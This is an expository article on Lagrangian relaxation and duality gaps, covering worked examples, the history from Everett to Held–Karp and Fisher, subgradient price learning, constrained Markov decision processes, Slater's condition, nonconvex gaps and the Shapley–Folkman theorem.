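# Lagrangian relaxation and duality gaps: what happens when a constraint is replaced by a price

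## How a constraint becomes a price

Lagrangian relaxation is a technique in mathematical optimisation for problems that limit which answers are acceptable. It replaces the limit with a price for exceeding it. The price per unit of excess is called the Lagrange multiplier, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Engineers have used the technique to schedule power stations, choose sites for warehouses and train machine-learning systems that must keep some measure of cost or harm under a threshold. A problem is usually much easier to solve with a price than with a strict limit, but the answer may not be the same.

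### The Lagrangian and the dual function

Take something to choose, x, which may be a single number, a delivery schedule or the weights of a neural network. There is an objective f(x) to make as small as possible and a constraint function g(x) that must not exceed zero. The constrained problem, or primal problem, is

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0.

A point x is feasible if it satisfies the constraint g(x) ≤ 0, and it violates the constraint if g(x) > 0. P* is the lowest value of f over the feasible points. Reversing the sign of the objective turns a maximisation problem into this form. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier.

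The Lagrangian combines the two functions into one:

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λg(x), with λ ≥ 0.

Here λ is the price per unit of g. The lecture notes *Lagrange dual problem* explain this using a firm. Let x describe how the firm operates, f(x) its costs, and g(x) ≤ 0 a limit on warehouse space or emissions. Under the Lagrangian, the firm may exceed the limit if it pays λ dollars for each unit of excess, and it receives λ dollars for each unit of the limit it leaves unused. This differs from an ordinary fine, which is zero for everyone who obeys. The price cannot be negative, because the firm would then earn money by exceeding the limit.

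Suppose now that an opponent may raise the price without limit after seeing x. Rosenberg, in *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization*, works through the two cases. If x is feasible, λg(x) is zero or negative, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, and what remains is f(x). If x is a violation, λg(x) grows for ever as λ grows and the maximum is infinite. It follows that

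P* = min over x of ( max over λ ≥ 0 of L(x, λ) ).

An unlimited price is therefore equivalent to the constraint. A finite price is weaker because it allows violations that reduce f enough. If a step across the limit lowers f by more than λ times the resulting increase in g, it also lowers the Lagrangian, and the minimiser of the Lagrangian may well violate the constraint.

Lagrangian relaxation reverses the order of the two choices: somebody fixes the price, and x comes afterwards. The minimum of the Lagrangian over x at a given price is the dual function, D(λ), and the highest value that D(λ) reaches at any price is the dual value, D*. How D* relates to P* takes two lines to prove. For any feasible x and any λ ≥ 0,

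f(x) ≥ f(x) + λg(x) ≥ D(λ),

the left inequality because λg(x) ≤ 0, the right one because D(λ) is the minimum of the middle expression over every x, feasible or not. Put the best feasible x on the left and the best price on the right, and P* ≥ D*.

This is called weak duality, and it holds for every problem, however irregular f and g are (Boyd and Vandenberghe, *Convex Optimization*). The difference P* − D* is the duality gap, and when it is zero, strong duality holds. Convex problems (roughly, those in which f and g are bowl-shaped) usually have strong duality. They are guaranteed to have it under Slater's condition, which requires that some point satisfy the constraint with room to spare.

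The dual function D(λ) is also concave, because for each fixed x the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and D(λ) is the lower envelope of those lines. A search for the best price therefore can't get stuck at a merely local maximum, even when the original problem has many local minima. But computing D(λ) at even one price requires finding the global minimum of the Lagrangian over x, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for a neural network.

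### A worked example

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows all of this at once:

minimise ½ax² − rx subject to x ≤ 1.

We can think of x as the speed of a machine, r as the reward per unit of speed, and ½ax² as wear, which grows faster as speed increases. With a = 1 and r = 3, the best speed without the limit is x = 3, where the objective is −4.5. The objective falls as x rises to 3, so the best speed with the limit is x = 1, which gives P* = ½ − 3 = −2.5.

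The priced version is ½x² − 3x + λ(x − 1). Setting its derivative in x to zero gives x = 3 − λ, and substituting that back gives D(λ) = −½(3 − λ)² − λ. This function peaks at λ = 2, where x = 1 and D* = −½ − 2 = −2.5. D* equals the constrained minimum, so the gap is zero, and the price produces the same x as the constraint.

| Price λ | x that minimises the Lagrangian | D(λ) | Position relative to the limit |
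| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | −4.5 | 2 over |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 1 over |
| 2 | 1 | −2.5 | exactly at it |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 1 under |

No value of D(λ) in the table exceeds −2.5, as weak duality requires. At a price of 1, the machine still runs too fast. At a price of 3, it stands still, which satisfies the limit but forfeits everything the limit allowed. For other values of a and r, with r larger than a, the right price is r − a. This price depends on the objective as much as on the constraint, which is awkward for anyone who must choose it in advance. A price of 2 is right when r = 3, but if r rises to 4, the same price yields x = 2, twice the permitted speed.

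### What the price measures

Suppose the gap is zero, and let x* and λ* be an optimal feasible point and an optimal price. Boyd and Vandenberghe write out the chain

f(x*) = D(λ*) ≤ f(x*) + λ*g(x*) ≤ f(x*).

Both ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too, and λ*g(x*) = 0. Therefore either the price is zero or the constraint holds with equality, a condition called complementary slackness. In the example, if a is changed to 4 and r stays at 3, the machine's best speed is 0.75 with or without the limit, and the optimal price is zero.

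The chain also shows that x* minimises the Lagrangian at the price λ*. Rosenberg warns that x* may not be the only minimiser. The argument does not show that any others are feasible.

The optimal price λ* also has an economic meaning. Let the perturbation function P(u) be the best attainable objective when the constraint becomes g(x) ≤ u, so that a positive u loosens the limit and a negative u tightens it. If the gap is zero and P is differentiable at u = 0, then λ* is minus the slope of P there. In the example, P(u) = ½(1 + u)² − 3(1 + u) for small u, so the slope at zero is −2, which matches the price of 2. Economists call λ* a shadow price, the marginal value of one more unit of the limit to whoever is bound by it.

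The economics teaching notes *Optimization with an equality constraint* illustrate this with a government inspector who offers to overlook a small violation in return for a bribe. With a = 1 and r = 3, raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 improves the best objective from −2.5 to −2.695, so the firm should be willing to pay up to 0.195. Multiplying the price by the violation gives 0.2, which slightly overestimates the gain. Tightening the limit to 0.9 worsens the objective by 0.205, slightly more than the same calculation predicts. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive from weak duality that P(u) ≥ P(0) − λ*u for every u, provided the original problem has no gap. Under that condition, the calculation never underestimates the gain from loosening a limit or overestimates the loss from tightening it.

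### Where the method came from

Lagrange multipliers were originally a calculus method that required differentiable functions. Hugh Everett dropped that requirement while working on weapons systems at the Institute for Defense Analyses. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) applied multipliers to arbitrary functions on any set, including sets of separate, indivisible options.

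His main theorem is that if x° minimises f(x) + λg(x), then x° also minimises f among all points with g(x) ≤ g(x°). (Any such point with a lower f would also have a lower Lagrangian, so x° would not be the minimiser.) In the second row of the table, for example, a price of 1 gives x = 2, which solves the problem with a limit of 2 but not the one with a limit of 1. So every price solves some constrained problem, and the difficulty is finding a price that solves the one at hand. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, observed that many practical problems have no such price, and that the user must then settle for one whose solution comes close to the limit.

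In the paper's abstract, Everett called the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true solution, though it may not find one. A letter in *Operations Research* (*Letters to the Editor*, 1965) denied that the method was fail-safe for simple problems with a nonconvex objective, because each priced problem was easy to solve but there was no visible way to combine the solutions into even a reasonable approximation of the answer. The two claims can both be true, since Everett's guarantee covers only the solutions the method finds and the letter objected to how often it finds nothing useful.

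The next step was to look for a bound instead of the solution itself. Held and Karp (1970), in *The Traveling-Salesman Problem and Minimum Spanning Trees*, studied the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They relaxed the tour to a "1-tree", a loop-free network over all the cities but one, with the last city attached by two links. A tour is exactly a 1-tree in which every city has two links, and the shortest 1-tree is easy to compute. Held and Karp then added a charge to every link that touches a given city. Since each tour uses two links per city, the charge lengthens all tours equally and preserves their ranking, but it can change which 1-tree is shortest. High charges reduce the number of links at cities that have too many. The charges may also be negative, because the constraint is an equality and a city can have too few links as well as too many. Subtracting the amount the charges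 add to every tour from the length of the shortest 1-tree gives a lower bound on the length of the best tour.

Such a bound is useful in branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into cases and discards a case once its lower bound exceeds the best answer found so far. Geoffrion named the approach Lagrangian relaxation in a 1974 paper on integer programs, problems whose variables must be whole numbers. He also proved that its bound is never worse than the one from the usual shortcut of letting the variables take fractional values. *The Lagrangian Relaxation Method for Solving Integer Programming Problems* (Fisher, 2004), a reprint of a 1981 review, collected the results of the first decade. On 18 travelling-salesman problems, the best bound equalled the optimum in 55.5% of cases, and the average bound was 99.5% of the average optimum.

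How tight the bound is depends heavily on which constraint one prices. In Fisher's example, the problem is to pack items into knapsacks of limited capacity at minimum cost, using each item exactly once. On 249 mostly small instances, pricing the "exactly once" rule closed the gap in 96% of cases. Pricing the capacities closed it in none, and the bound averaged 69.1% of the optimum.

A tight bound did not guarantee a usable packing. Fisher reports that the priced problem rarely yields a feasible solution along the way. More often the solution is nearly feasible, with an item assigned to two knapsacks or to none, and a separate procedure has to repair it. Operations researchers in the 1970s could tolerate this because they wanted the bound from the priced problem and relied on branch and bound to find the answer. Machine learning normally has no such second stage, so people deploy whatever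 x the priced problem produces.

### Fixed, learned and squared charges

The simplest way to use a price is as a fixed penalty, chosen before training and never changed. The result then depends on the guess, as the table shows, and guessing correctly in the example requires knowing both a and r.

The alternative is to learn the price. The most popular rule in Fisher's survey, the subgradient method, solves the priced problem exactly at the current price and then moves the price in proportion to the violation:

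new λ = old λ + t × g(x), or zero if that comes out negative,

where t is a step size. The price rises while the constraint is violated and falls when there is slack. Fisher cites the basic guarantee: D(λ) converges to D* if the steps shrink towards zero but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. It is a guarantee about the value, and it is silent on whether any particular x along the way is feasible.

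If the example starts at λ = 0 with step size t = ½, the price rises through 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2, while x falls through 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 towards 1. Every x in this sequence breaks the limit. If it starts at λ = 4, x approaches 1 from below, so every x satisfies the limit but earns less reward than the solution. In neural network training, the inner problem is too hard to solve again at each price, so a primal-dual method updates the model and the price together in small steps. The pair may then circle the solution instead of converging to it.

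A third kind of charge replaces λg(x) with ½ρ × (violation)², where ρ is a fixed number. It gives no credit for slack. It also charges almost nothing for a very small violation, so it never quite enforces a binding limit. In the example the minimiser is x = 1 + 2/(1 + ρ), which is 1.2 for ρ = 9 and 1.02 for ρ = 99. Larger values of ρ bring x closer to the limit but make the problem numerically harder. At the minimiser the squared charge acts like a linear price, with a marginal charge of ρ times the violation. This is 1.8 and 1.98 in the two cases, and it approaches the true multiplier of 2 as ρ grows. An augmented Lagrangian contains both the linear price and the squared term. With λ = 2 it gives x = 1 exactly, whatever the value of ρ.

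### Policies and constrained Markov decision processes

Much of the machine-learning work on constraints is about choosing how an agent behaves over time. A Markov decision process models this behavior as a series of steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for picking actions, and it may be random.

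A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost at every step and a limit on the total. If R(π) is the expected accumulated reward of a policy and C(π) its expected accumulated cost, the problem is

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b.

In the earlier notation, f is −R(π) and g is C(π) − b. R(π) and C(π) are both sums over steps, so minimising the Lagrangian at a given price λ means maximising the expected sum of (reward − λ × cost). This is an ordinary decision problem with an altered reward, so standard reinforcement-learning software can run on it without modification, which largely explains why the method is so common in this field.

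The limit applies to an expectation, so a policy that uses nothing in nine runs out of ten and 10b in the tenth is feasible. Allowing random actions also changes the problem. Brooks and Geoffrion noted in 1966 that if one may choose at random from a finite list of options and count only the average objective and average resource use, the problem becomes a linear program, which is far easier to solve. They added that where random choice is acceptable, the problem should have been formulated that way from the start. Whether it is acceptable depends on the application.

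### Three questions

To replace a constraint by a price is to make a claim, and the claim has three parts that people often run together:

- Equal value: does the best price give the priced problem the same optimal value as the constrained one, so that P* = D*?
- A feasible solution: does solving the priced problem at that price deliver an actual x, or an actual policy, that obeys the constraint and comes close to P*?
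- Obedience during training: does the constraint hold while the price is still being learned?

For the machine with a speed limit of 1, the constrained problem and the priced problem have the same optimal value, and at a price of 2 the solution satisfies the limit. Whether the machine stays within the limit during training depends on the starting price. If the price starts at zero, the machine exceeds the limit at every step until the price reaches 2.

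## Convex problems: when the right price gives the same answer as the rule

Pricing works best on convex problems. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A constrained problem is convex if f and g are convex and the set that x comes from contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The machine with a speed limit is such a problem, and a price of 2 gave it the same speed as the limit did. The perturbation function P(u), the best objective under the limit g(x) ≤ u, explains why. (Where a function only approaches its lowest value without reaching it, "minimum" here means the value it approaches.)

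### A line under the curve

One can minimise the Lagrangian in two stages: first find the best x for each limit u, then choose among the limits. The first stage produces P(u), so

D(λ) = min over u of ( P(u) + λu ).

*Lecture 5* (2026), notes from a course at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, builds the whole theory on this identity. We can picture it by plotting P against u and sliding a straight line of slope −λ up from below until it touches the graph. The line's height at u = 0 is then D(λ). The graph's height there is P*, so the duality gap is the vertical distance at u = 0 between the graph and whichever of these lines is highest at that point.

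In the running example with a = 1 and r = 3, P(u) is ½(1 + u)² − 3(1 + u) until u = 2, and flat at −4.5 after that. A line of slope −1 touches the graph at u = 1, where P is −4, and reaches height −3 at u = 0, which is the value of D(1) in the earlier table. A line of slope −2 touches the graph at u = 0, at height −2.5, so there is no gap.

When f and g are convex, P is convex too. The point halfway between the best x for one limit and the best x for another has a g value no higher than the average of the two limits and an f value no higher than the average of the two objectives. The best objective at the halfway limit is therefore no worse than the average of the two objectives, as convexity of P requires. At each point away from the ends of its range, a convex curve has a line that touches it there and never rises above it. If the curve has a corner at u = 0, several such lines touch it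 there, and each gives a correct price.

### The proof, and what each assumption does

At the end of its range, a convex curve may become so steep that only a vertical line touches it, which corresponds to an infinite price. Slater's condition, which requires some point x̃ with g(x̃) < 0, excludes that case. If a convex problem meets this condition and P* is finite, then D* = P* and some finite price attains D*. *Lecture 5* (Li, 2026) traces the condition to a 1950 discussion paper that Morton Slater wrote for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group, and never published in a journal.

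Iancu (2025), in *Lectures 8-9*, gives a short geometric proof. Let A be the set of pairs (u, t) for which some x achieves g(x) ≤ u and f(x) ≤ t. This is essentially the region on and above the graph of P, and it is convex because f and g are. Let B be the vertical half-line of points (0, t) with t below P*. The two sets cannot overlap, because a shared point would mean a feasible x with an objective better than P*. Two convex sets that do not overlap have a straight line between them, so there are numbers α and μ, not both zero, with

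αg(x) + μf(x) ≥ μP* for every x.

Neither α nor μ can be negative, since A extends infinitely upwards and to the right. If μ is positive, divide by it and write λ for α/μ. Then f(x) + λg(x) ≥ P* for every x, so D(λ) ≥ P*. Weak duality gives D(λ) ≤ P*, so the two are equal and the gap is zero. If μ is zero, the separating line is vertical, α is positive, and αg(x) ≥ 0 for every x. This contradicts g(x̃) < 0, so μ must be positive.

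Convexity therefore supplies the separating line, and Slater's condition is needed only to tilt it away from the vertical. The point x̃ also puts a ceiling on the price. Since P* = D(λ*) ≤ f(x̃) + λ*g(x̃),

λ* ≤ (f(x̃) − P*) / (−g(x̃)).

A stationary machine has f = 0 and one unit of slack, so this formula caps the price at 2.5, compared with the true price of 2. In *Strong Duality via Convex Conjugacy*, Mishkin proves more generally that the set of optimal prices is bounded under Slater's condition.

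The condition is stronger than it needs to be. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that linear constraints do not need slack, so a linear program with a feasible point and a finite optimum never has a gap. Minimising x² subject to x² ≤ 0 also allows no slack, yet every price gives the correct answer, x = 0.

These results concern only whether the two problems have the same optimal value. Getting a feasible solution from the priced problem requires more, because Slater's condition doesn't even guarantee that an optimal x exists. TTIC gives the example of minimising t subject to exp(−x) ≤ t. The point x = 0, t = 2 satisfies the constraint with slack, the correct price is 1, and both optimal values are zero. But exp(−x) is positive for every x, so no feasible point attains that value.

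If a best feasible x* exists and f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches, then x* is the only minimiser of the Lagrangian at λ*, so solving the priced problem returns x*. The speed example meets both conditions. Without strict convexity, the Lagrangian may have other minimisers that break the limit, which matters a great deal for policies.

### Two convex problems where pricing fails

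The first failure is the problem

minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0.

Only x = 0 is feasible, so P* = 0. The Lagrangian is x + λx². At a price of zero it has no minimum, and at any positive price its minimiser is x = −1/(2λ), which gives D(λ) = −1/(4λ). D(λ) approaches zero as the price rises but never reaches it. At a price of 100, for example, x is −0.005 and D(λ) is −0.0025. The duality gap is therefore zero, but no finite price produces a feasible x.

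Here P(u) = −√u for u ≥ 0, and no x satisfies a negative limit. The graph drops vertically at its starting point, u = 0, so loosening the limit by a tiny amount brings a gain far larger than the change in the limit. A learned price would keep rising forever. With the subgradient rule, a step size of 1 and a starting price of 1, it would reach only about 91 after a million steps, and the x at each step would violate the constraint, though by less and less.

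The trouble comes partly from how the rule is written. The constraint |x| ≤ 0 permits the same x, but the Lagrangian x + λ|x| has its only minimum at x = 0 for any price above 1. Squaring a small violation makes it much smaller, so a price on the square is too weak to prevent small violations.

The second failure is worse. It is the problem

minimise exp(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ 0, with y > 0.

In *6.253*, the solutions to an MIT exam, Bertsekas (2010) verifies that the constraint function is convex. The constraint forces x to be zero and leaves y free, so P* = exp(0) = 1. When a price replaces the constraint, x can grow to reduce exp(−x) while y grows much faster to shrink the charge λx²/y. At a price of 1,000, for instance, x = 10 and y = 1,000,000,000 bring the Lagrangian down to about 0.00015. Increasing x and y further in this way brings it as close to zero as one likes at any price, so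 D(λ) = 0 for every λ, D* = 0, and the gap is 1.

The perturbation function is convex but jumps from 1 at u = 0 to 0 for every positive u. A line that stays below the graph can't be above zero just to the right of u = 0, so it can't be above zero at u = 0 either. Mishkin shows that when f and g are convex and continuous, a gap can arise only from a jump of this kind. Bertsekas adds that loosening the limit to any positive u removes the gap, because Slater's condition then holds. However, this changes the problem, lowering its optimal value from 1 to 0.

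A bound on y also closes the gap. Iancu gives a theorem that P* = D* for convex problems without slack if the functions are suitably continuous and the feasible points that achieve any given objective level form a closed, bounded set. The theorem does not guarantee a finite optimal price. If y must lie between 1 and 1,000, the perturbation function becomes exp(−√(1000u)), which falls vertically at u = 0, as in the first failure, instead of jumping. Reducing x to 0.01 then takes a price of roughly 50,000, and no finite price reduces it to zero.

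Both examples set a limit of zero on a quantity that can't be negative. Any such limit violates Slater's condition, because nothing can fall strictly below it. The same is true of any limit set exactly at the lowest attainable level. There may still be no gap, as the linear case shows, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. A designer who wants that guarantee has to set the limit at least slightly above the minimum.

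### Every price enforces some limit

Everett's theorem says that a minimiser at any price also solves the constrained problem whose limit equals the level that minimiser reaches. The theorem requires neither convexity nor slack. On the graph of P, the line of slope −λ touches the curve at the limit u that the price λ enforces. In the running example with r = 3, a price of λ enforces a speed limit of 3 − λ, so a price of 2.5 enforces a limit of exactly 0.5.

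The price may enforce a limit other than the intended one. This mistake is easy to miss because a minimiser of the Lagrangian is efficient whatever the price, meaning that no other x achieves a lower objective without a higher g.

At least the error has a predictable direction. Let x₁ minimise the Lagrangian at price λ₁ and x₂ at a higher price λ₂. Writing down that each is at least as good as the other at its own price, and adding the two inequalities, gives

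(λ₂ − λ₁)(g(x₂) − g(x₁)) ≤ 0.

A higher price never increases g, so the subgradient method, which solves each priced problem exactly, moves the price in the right direction. In a convex problem with slack, a suitable price exists. In a nonconvex problem, g may jump past the wanted limit as the price changes.

Brooks and Geoffrion gave a test for when to stop searching, which relaxes Everett's requirement that the minimiser meet the limit exactly. A point x and a price λ ≥ 0 pass if x minimises the Lagrangian at λ, x is feasible, and g(x) = 0 whenever λ is positive. They point out that such a pair is a saddle point of the Lagrangian, meaning that x minimises it when the price is fixed at λ, and λ maximises it when x is fixed. Any pair that passes the test is optimal, however it was found.

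For differentiable convex problems, one can check the first part by setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero, which gives the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. According to Li, William Karush derived them in a 1939 master's thesis that went unnoticed, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them independently in 1951.

### The right price belongs to one problem

By strong duality, every convex problem with slack has a correct price, but that price may not be correct for the next problem. In the running example, if r rises from 3 to 5 and the price stays at 2, the minimiser of ½x² − 5x + 2(x − 1) is x = 3, three times the permitted speed. The rule x ≤ 1 would still give x = 1, and the price that reproduces it is now 4. Since D(4) = −4.5 = P*, the new problem has no gap either.

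Other changes have the same effect:

| Situation | a | r | x at a price of 2 | x under the rule | Correct price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original problem | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward rises | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward and wear both double | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Wear halves | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Reward falls | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The third row changes only the units of the objective f. Multiplying f by any positive number leaves the constrained solution unchanged and multiplies the correct price by the same number. In the fourth row, the machine wears out half as fast, so running it at high speed becomes more attractive, and the old price is too low to prevent that.

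The same is true of an agent that maximises reward minus λ × cost. If its designer fixes λ and the agent later gets better tools, higher-reward tasks or a rescaled reward, the best policy under the old λ may accumulate far more cost than the limit b allows.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue on these grounds against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements in deep learning. They accept that a fixed penalty is justified in convex problems if the correct coefficient is known. But they say coefficients rarely transfer between problems, because their effect depends on the scale and shape of the objective and constraint functions. A limit transfers more easily because it is in the same units as the constraint.

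The shift in x is a fault if the limit is the actual requirement and the price is only a means of imposing it. But if each unit of excess speed does a fixed amount of damage, and 2 is a good estimate of that damage, then running faster when the reward rises is the right response, and a rigid limit wastes an opportunity. Ramirez and colleagues allow for this, saying that penalties may suit quantities that are really soft preferences.

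A designer might set the price high enough for the worst case. If r could reach 5, a price of 4 would keep the speed at or below 1. But at r = 3 the same price would stop the machine entirely, assuming it can't run backwards, because the Lagrangian also rewards speeds below the limit. An ordinary fine charges only for the excess, so any fine of 4 or more per unit holds x at exactly 1 for every r from 1 to 5. The designer still needs to know how high r can go, and the kink in the charge at the limit makes the problem harder for gradient-based methods.

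The better reply is to learn the price. The subgradient rule from the previous section does not contain r at all. It contains only the measured violation, and it stops moving a positive price when g(x) = 0, wherever that happens to be. Suppose the price has settled at 2 when r jumps to 5, and the step size is ½. The price then climbs through 3, 3.5 and 3.75 towards 4, while x falls from 3 through 2, 1.5 and 1.25 towards 1. Each step raises the price by half the current violation, so a total rise of 2 requires violations that add up to 4. In general, as long as the price stays above zero,

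total violation = rise in the price ÷ step size.

A larger step size shortens the delay, but too large a step makes the price overshoot. Learning makes the two values equal again and, in this example, restores the feasible solution, but the constraint is violated while the price adjusts. Learning works only as long as somebody keeps measuring the violation and updating both the price and x. If training ends, the price is fixed again, at a value that was correct for the last problem it was trained on.

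## Nonconvex problems: when no price gives the constrained solution

In the speed example, learning the price led back to the limit after the reward changed, because the new problem also had a correct price. A nonconvex problem may have no correct price to learn, as an example with one variable shows.

### A problem with no correct price

Ramirez and colleagues work through an example that they adapted from two 2021 blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova:

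minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2.

Here ε is a fixed limit between 0 and 1. As x grows from 0 to π/2, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1, so the best x is the largest the limit allows, x = arcsin ε, which gives P* = √(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6 ≈ 0.524, and P* ≈ 0.866.

The Lagrangian is cos x + λ(sin x − ε). Its second derivative in x is −cos x − λ sin x, which is negative throughout the range except at x = π/2 when λ = 0. The Lagrangian is therefore strictly concave in x, so its minimum must be at an endpoint. It equals 1 − λε at x = 0 and λ(1 − ε) at x = π/2, so the minimum is at x = π/2 when λ is below 1 and at x = 0 when λ is above 1.

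Any price below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x = 1, which violates the constraint for every ε below 1. Any price above 1 gives x = 0, which is feasible but uses none of the limit and has the highest cost in the range. At a price of exactly 1, the two ends tie and every x between them is worse, so no price gives π/6.

The dual function is the smaller of the two end values. It rises until λ = 1 and falls after that, so D* = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.5:

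| Price λ | x that minimises the Lagrangian | D(λ) | sin x, against a limit of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | π/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.577 | π/2 | 0.289 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 or π/2 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The duality gap is 0.866 − 0.5 = 0.366. For other limits ε, the gap is √(1 − ε²) − (1 − ε), which peaks at 0.414 when ε is about 0.707 and shrinks to zero as ε approaches 0 or 1. The best price therefore gives neither the right value nor a solution that is both feasible and close to optimal.

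The price of 0.577 in the table is what a textbook calculation gives. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero at x = arcsin ε, as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions require, gives λ = ε/√(1 − ε²), which is 0.577 for ε = 0.5. In a convex problem, that would prove x = π/6 optimal at this price. Here the Lagrangian is concave in x, so the point where its derivative is zero is its maximum. At λ = 0.577 the Lagrangian is 0.866 at π/6, 0.711 at 0 and 0.289 at π/2. The constrained solution therefore has the highest Lagrangian of any x in the range, and a minimiser picks π/2, which violates the constraint. When ε is above 0.707, the multiplier exceeds 1 and the minimiser picks x = 0 instead.

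Learning the price with the subgradient rule doesn't give the constrained solution either. Suppose ε = 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and the price has reached 0.98. The minimiser is π/2, which exceeds the limit by 0.5, so the price rises to 1.03. The minimiser is now 0, which leaves 0.5 unused, so the price falls back to 0.98. This cycle repeats forever and violates the constraint at every second step. Smaller steps bring the price closer to 1 and D(λ) closer to D*, but x still jumps between 0 and π/2.

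### The gap on the graph

The earlier picture of a line sliding up under the perturbation function explains the failure. Loosening the limit by u changes the best objective to P(u) = √(1 − (ε + u)²), until the limit reaches 1. Plotted against the limit ε + u, this is a quarter circle that starts at height 1, ends at height 0 and bulges upwards in between. A straight line rising from below meets one of the ends first, so it can't touch the middle without cutting through the curve elsewhere.

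The line joining the two ends of the curve is higher at the limit ε than any other line that stays below the curve. Its height there is 1 − ε, which is D*. This line is the convex envelope of the quarter circle, the highest convex function that never exceeds it. In other problems too, D* is the height of the envelope at u = 0, provided the limit lies strictly inside the range of limits that some x can meet. P* is the height of the graph at the same point, and the gap is the distance between the two. A straight line that stays below the graph can touch it only where the graph meets its envelope, so two perturbation functions with the same envelope have the same dual value, even if their graphs differ above it.

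Everett's theorem still holds here, but every price above 1 gives the solution for a limit of 0, and every price below 1 gives the solution for a limit of 1. Ramirez and colleagues connect this to a classical result about problems with several objectives. Minimising a weighted sum of the objectives can miss nonconvex parts of the Pareto front, which is the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

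A nonconvex problem need not have a gap. Dey and Xu (2026), in *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems*, point out that strong duality requires only that the set of attainable pairs of objective and constraint values be convex, along with some regularity conditions. A quadratic objective with a single quadratic constraint is a well-known case in which the dual is tight even without convexity. For instance, take

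minimise −x² subject to x² ≤ 1.

The objective is concave, but P(u) = −(1 + u) is a straight line, so it coincides with its envelope. At a price of 1, the Lagrangian is −x² + (x² − 1) = −1 for every x, and D* = P* = −1. Although the optimal values are equal, every x minimises the Lagrangian, including values that violate the constraint, such as x = 100.

### Closing the gap with a coin toss

In the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, choosing between x = 0 and x = π/2 by a fair coin toss gives an average sin x of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average cos x of 0.5, which equals D*. For other values of ε, choosing x = π/2 with probability ε and x = 0 otherwise gives an average cos x of 1 − ε, which again equals D*.

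This works because random choice can achieve averages that no single choice can. The convex hull of a set consists of its points and all their weighted averages, and Dey and Xu prove that every point in the hull is the mean of a random draw from the set. If only averages count, the attainable pairs of objective and constraint values form a convex set, and the perturbation function drops to its convex envelope.

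But half the draws use twice the original limit, and the saving comes entirely from them. If every draw had to satisfy sin x ≤ 0.5, each would cost at least 0.866, and so would the average. Replacing the coin with the average of its two outcomes, x = π/4, doesn't work either, because sin x is then 0.707, which is over the limit.

Randomisation therefore closes the gap by changing the constraint, so that it applies only to the mean over many uses rather than to each x actually used. Limiting the mean may be enough for the rule's purpose. A limit on a factory's annual emissions, for example, lets clean days offset dirty ones. But a crane's load limit must hold for every lift, because a light load on Monday does not stop an overload from breaking the cable on Tuesday. The zero-gap theorems for policies in reinforcement learning also concern limits on averages.

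### Many small terms

A gap can also become negligible without any randomness, if the problem is a sum of many separate parts under a shared limit. Suppose there are n copies of the cosine problem, each with its own x, and the limit applies to their total:

minimise the sum of cos xᵢ subject to the sum of sin xᵢ ≤ n/2.

With two copies, setting one to π/2 and the other to 0 meets the limit exactly at a total cost of 1. This replaces the coin's random choice with a fixed assignment. D* is also 1, so there is no gap. With three copies, the best choice is π/2, 0 and π/6, which costs 1.866 against a D* of 1.5. With 101 copies, the best choice is fifty at π/2, fifty at 0 and one at π/6, which costs 50.866 against a D* of 50.5. The gap is still 0.366, but that is only 0.7% of the dual value.

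The Shapley–Folkman theorem generalises this. Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman proved it in private correspondence, and the economist Ross Starr published it in 1969 in work on markets with nonconvex preferences. The theorem concerns sums formed by taking one point from each of n sets in d-dimensional space. Any weighted average of such sums can also be written as a single sum in which at most d sets contribute a weighted average of their points and every other set contributes one of its own points.

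Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont (2024), in *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman*, give a proof by counting. The target is a sum of weighted averages, one from each set. The weights must satisfy d equations to reproduce the target and n more to make each set's weights add up to one. If such a system has a solution in non-negative weights, it has one with at most n + d positive weights. Each set needs at least one of these, leaving at most d others, so at most d sets can have more than one.

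In an optimisation problem with m shared constraints, each term contributes its objective value and its use of the m limits, which makes m + 1 dimensions. At most m + 1 terms then need an average, and the extra cost comes from replacing those averages by actual choices. The nonconvexity of a function is the greatest distance between the function and its convex envelope. For the cosine problem, with sin x as the variable, it is 0.414. A 1976 bound by Aubin and Ekeland, which Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont restate for linear constraints and terms whose variables have convex ranges, is

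P* − D* ≤ (m + 1) × the largest nonconvexity of any term.

The bound on the duality gap does not depend on the number of terms, so as terms are added and the total cost grows, the gap becomes a smaller share of the total.

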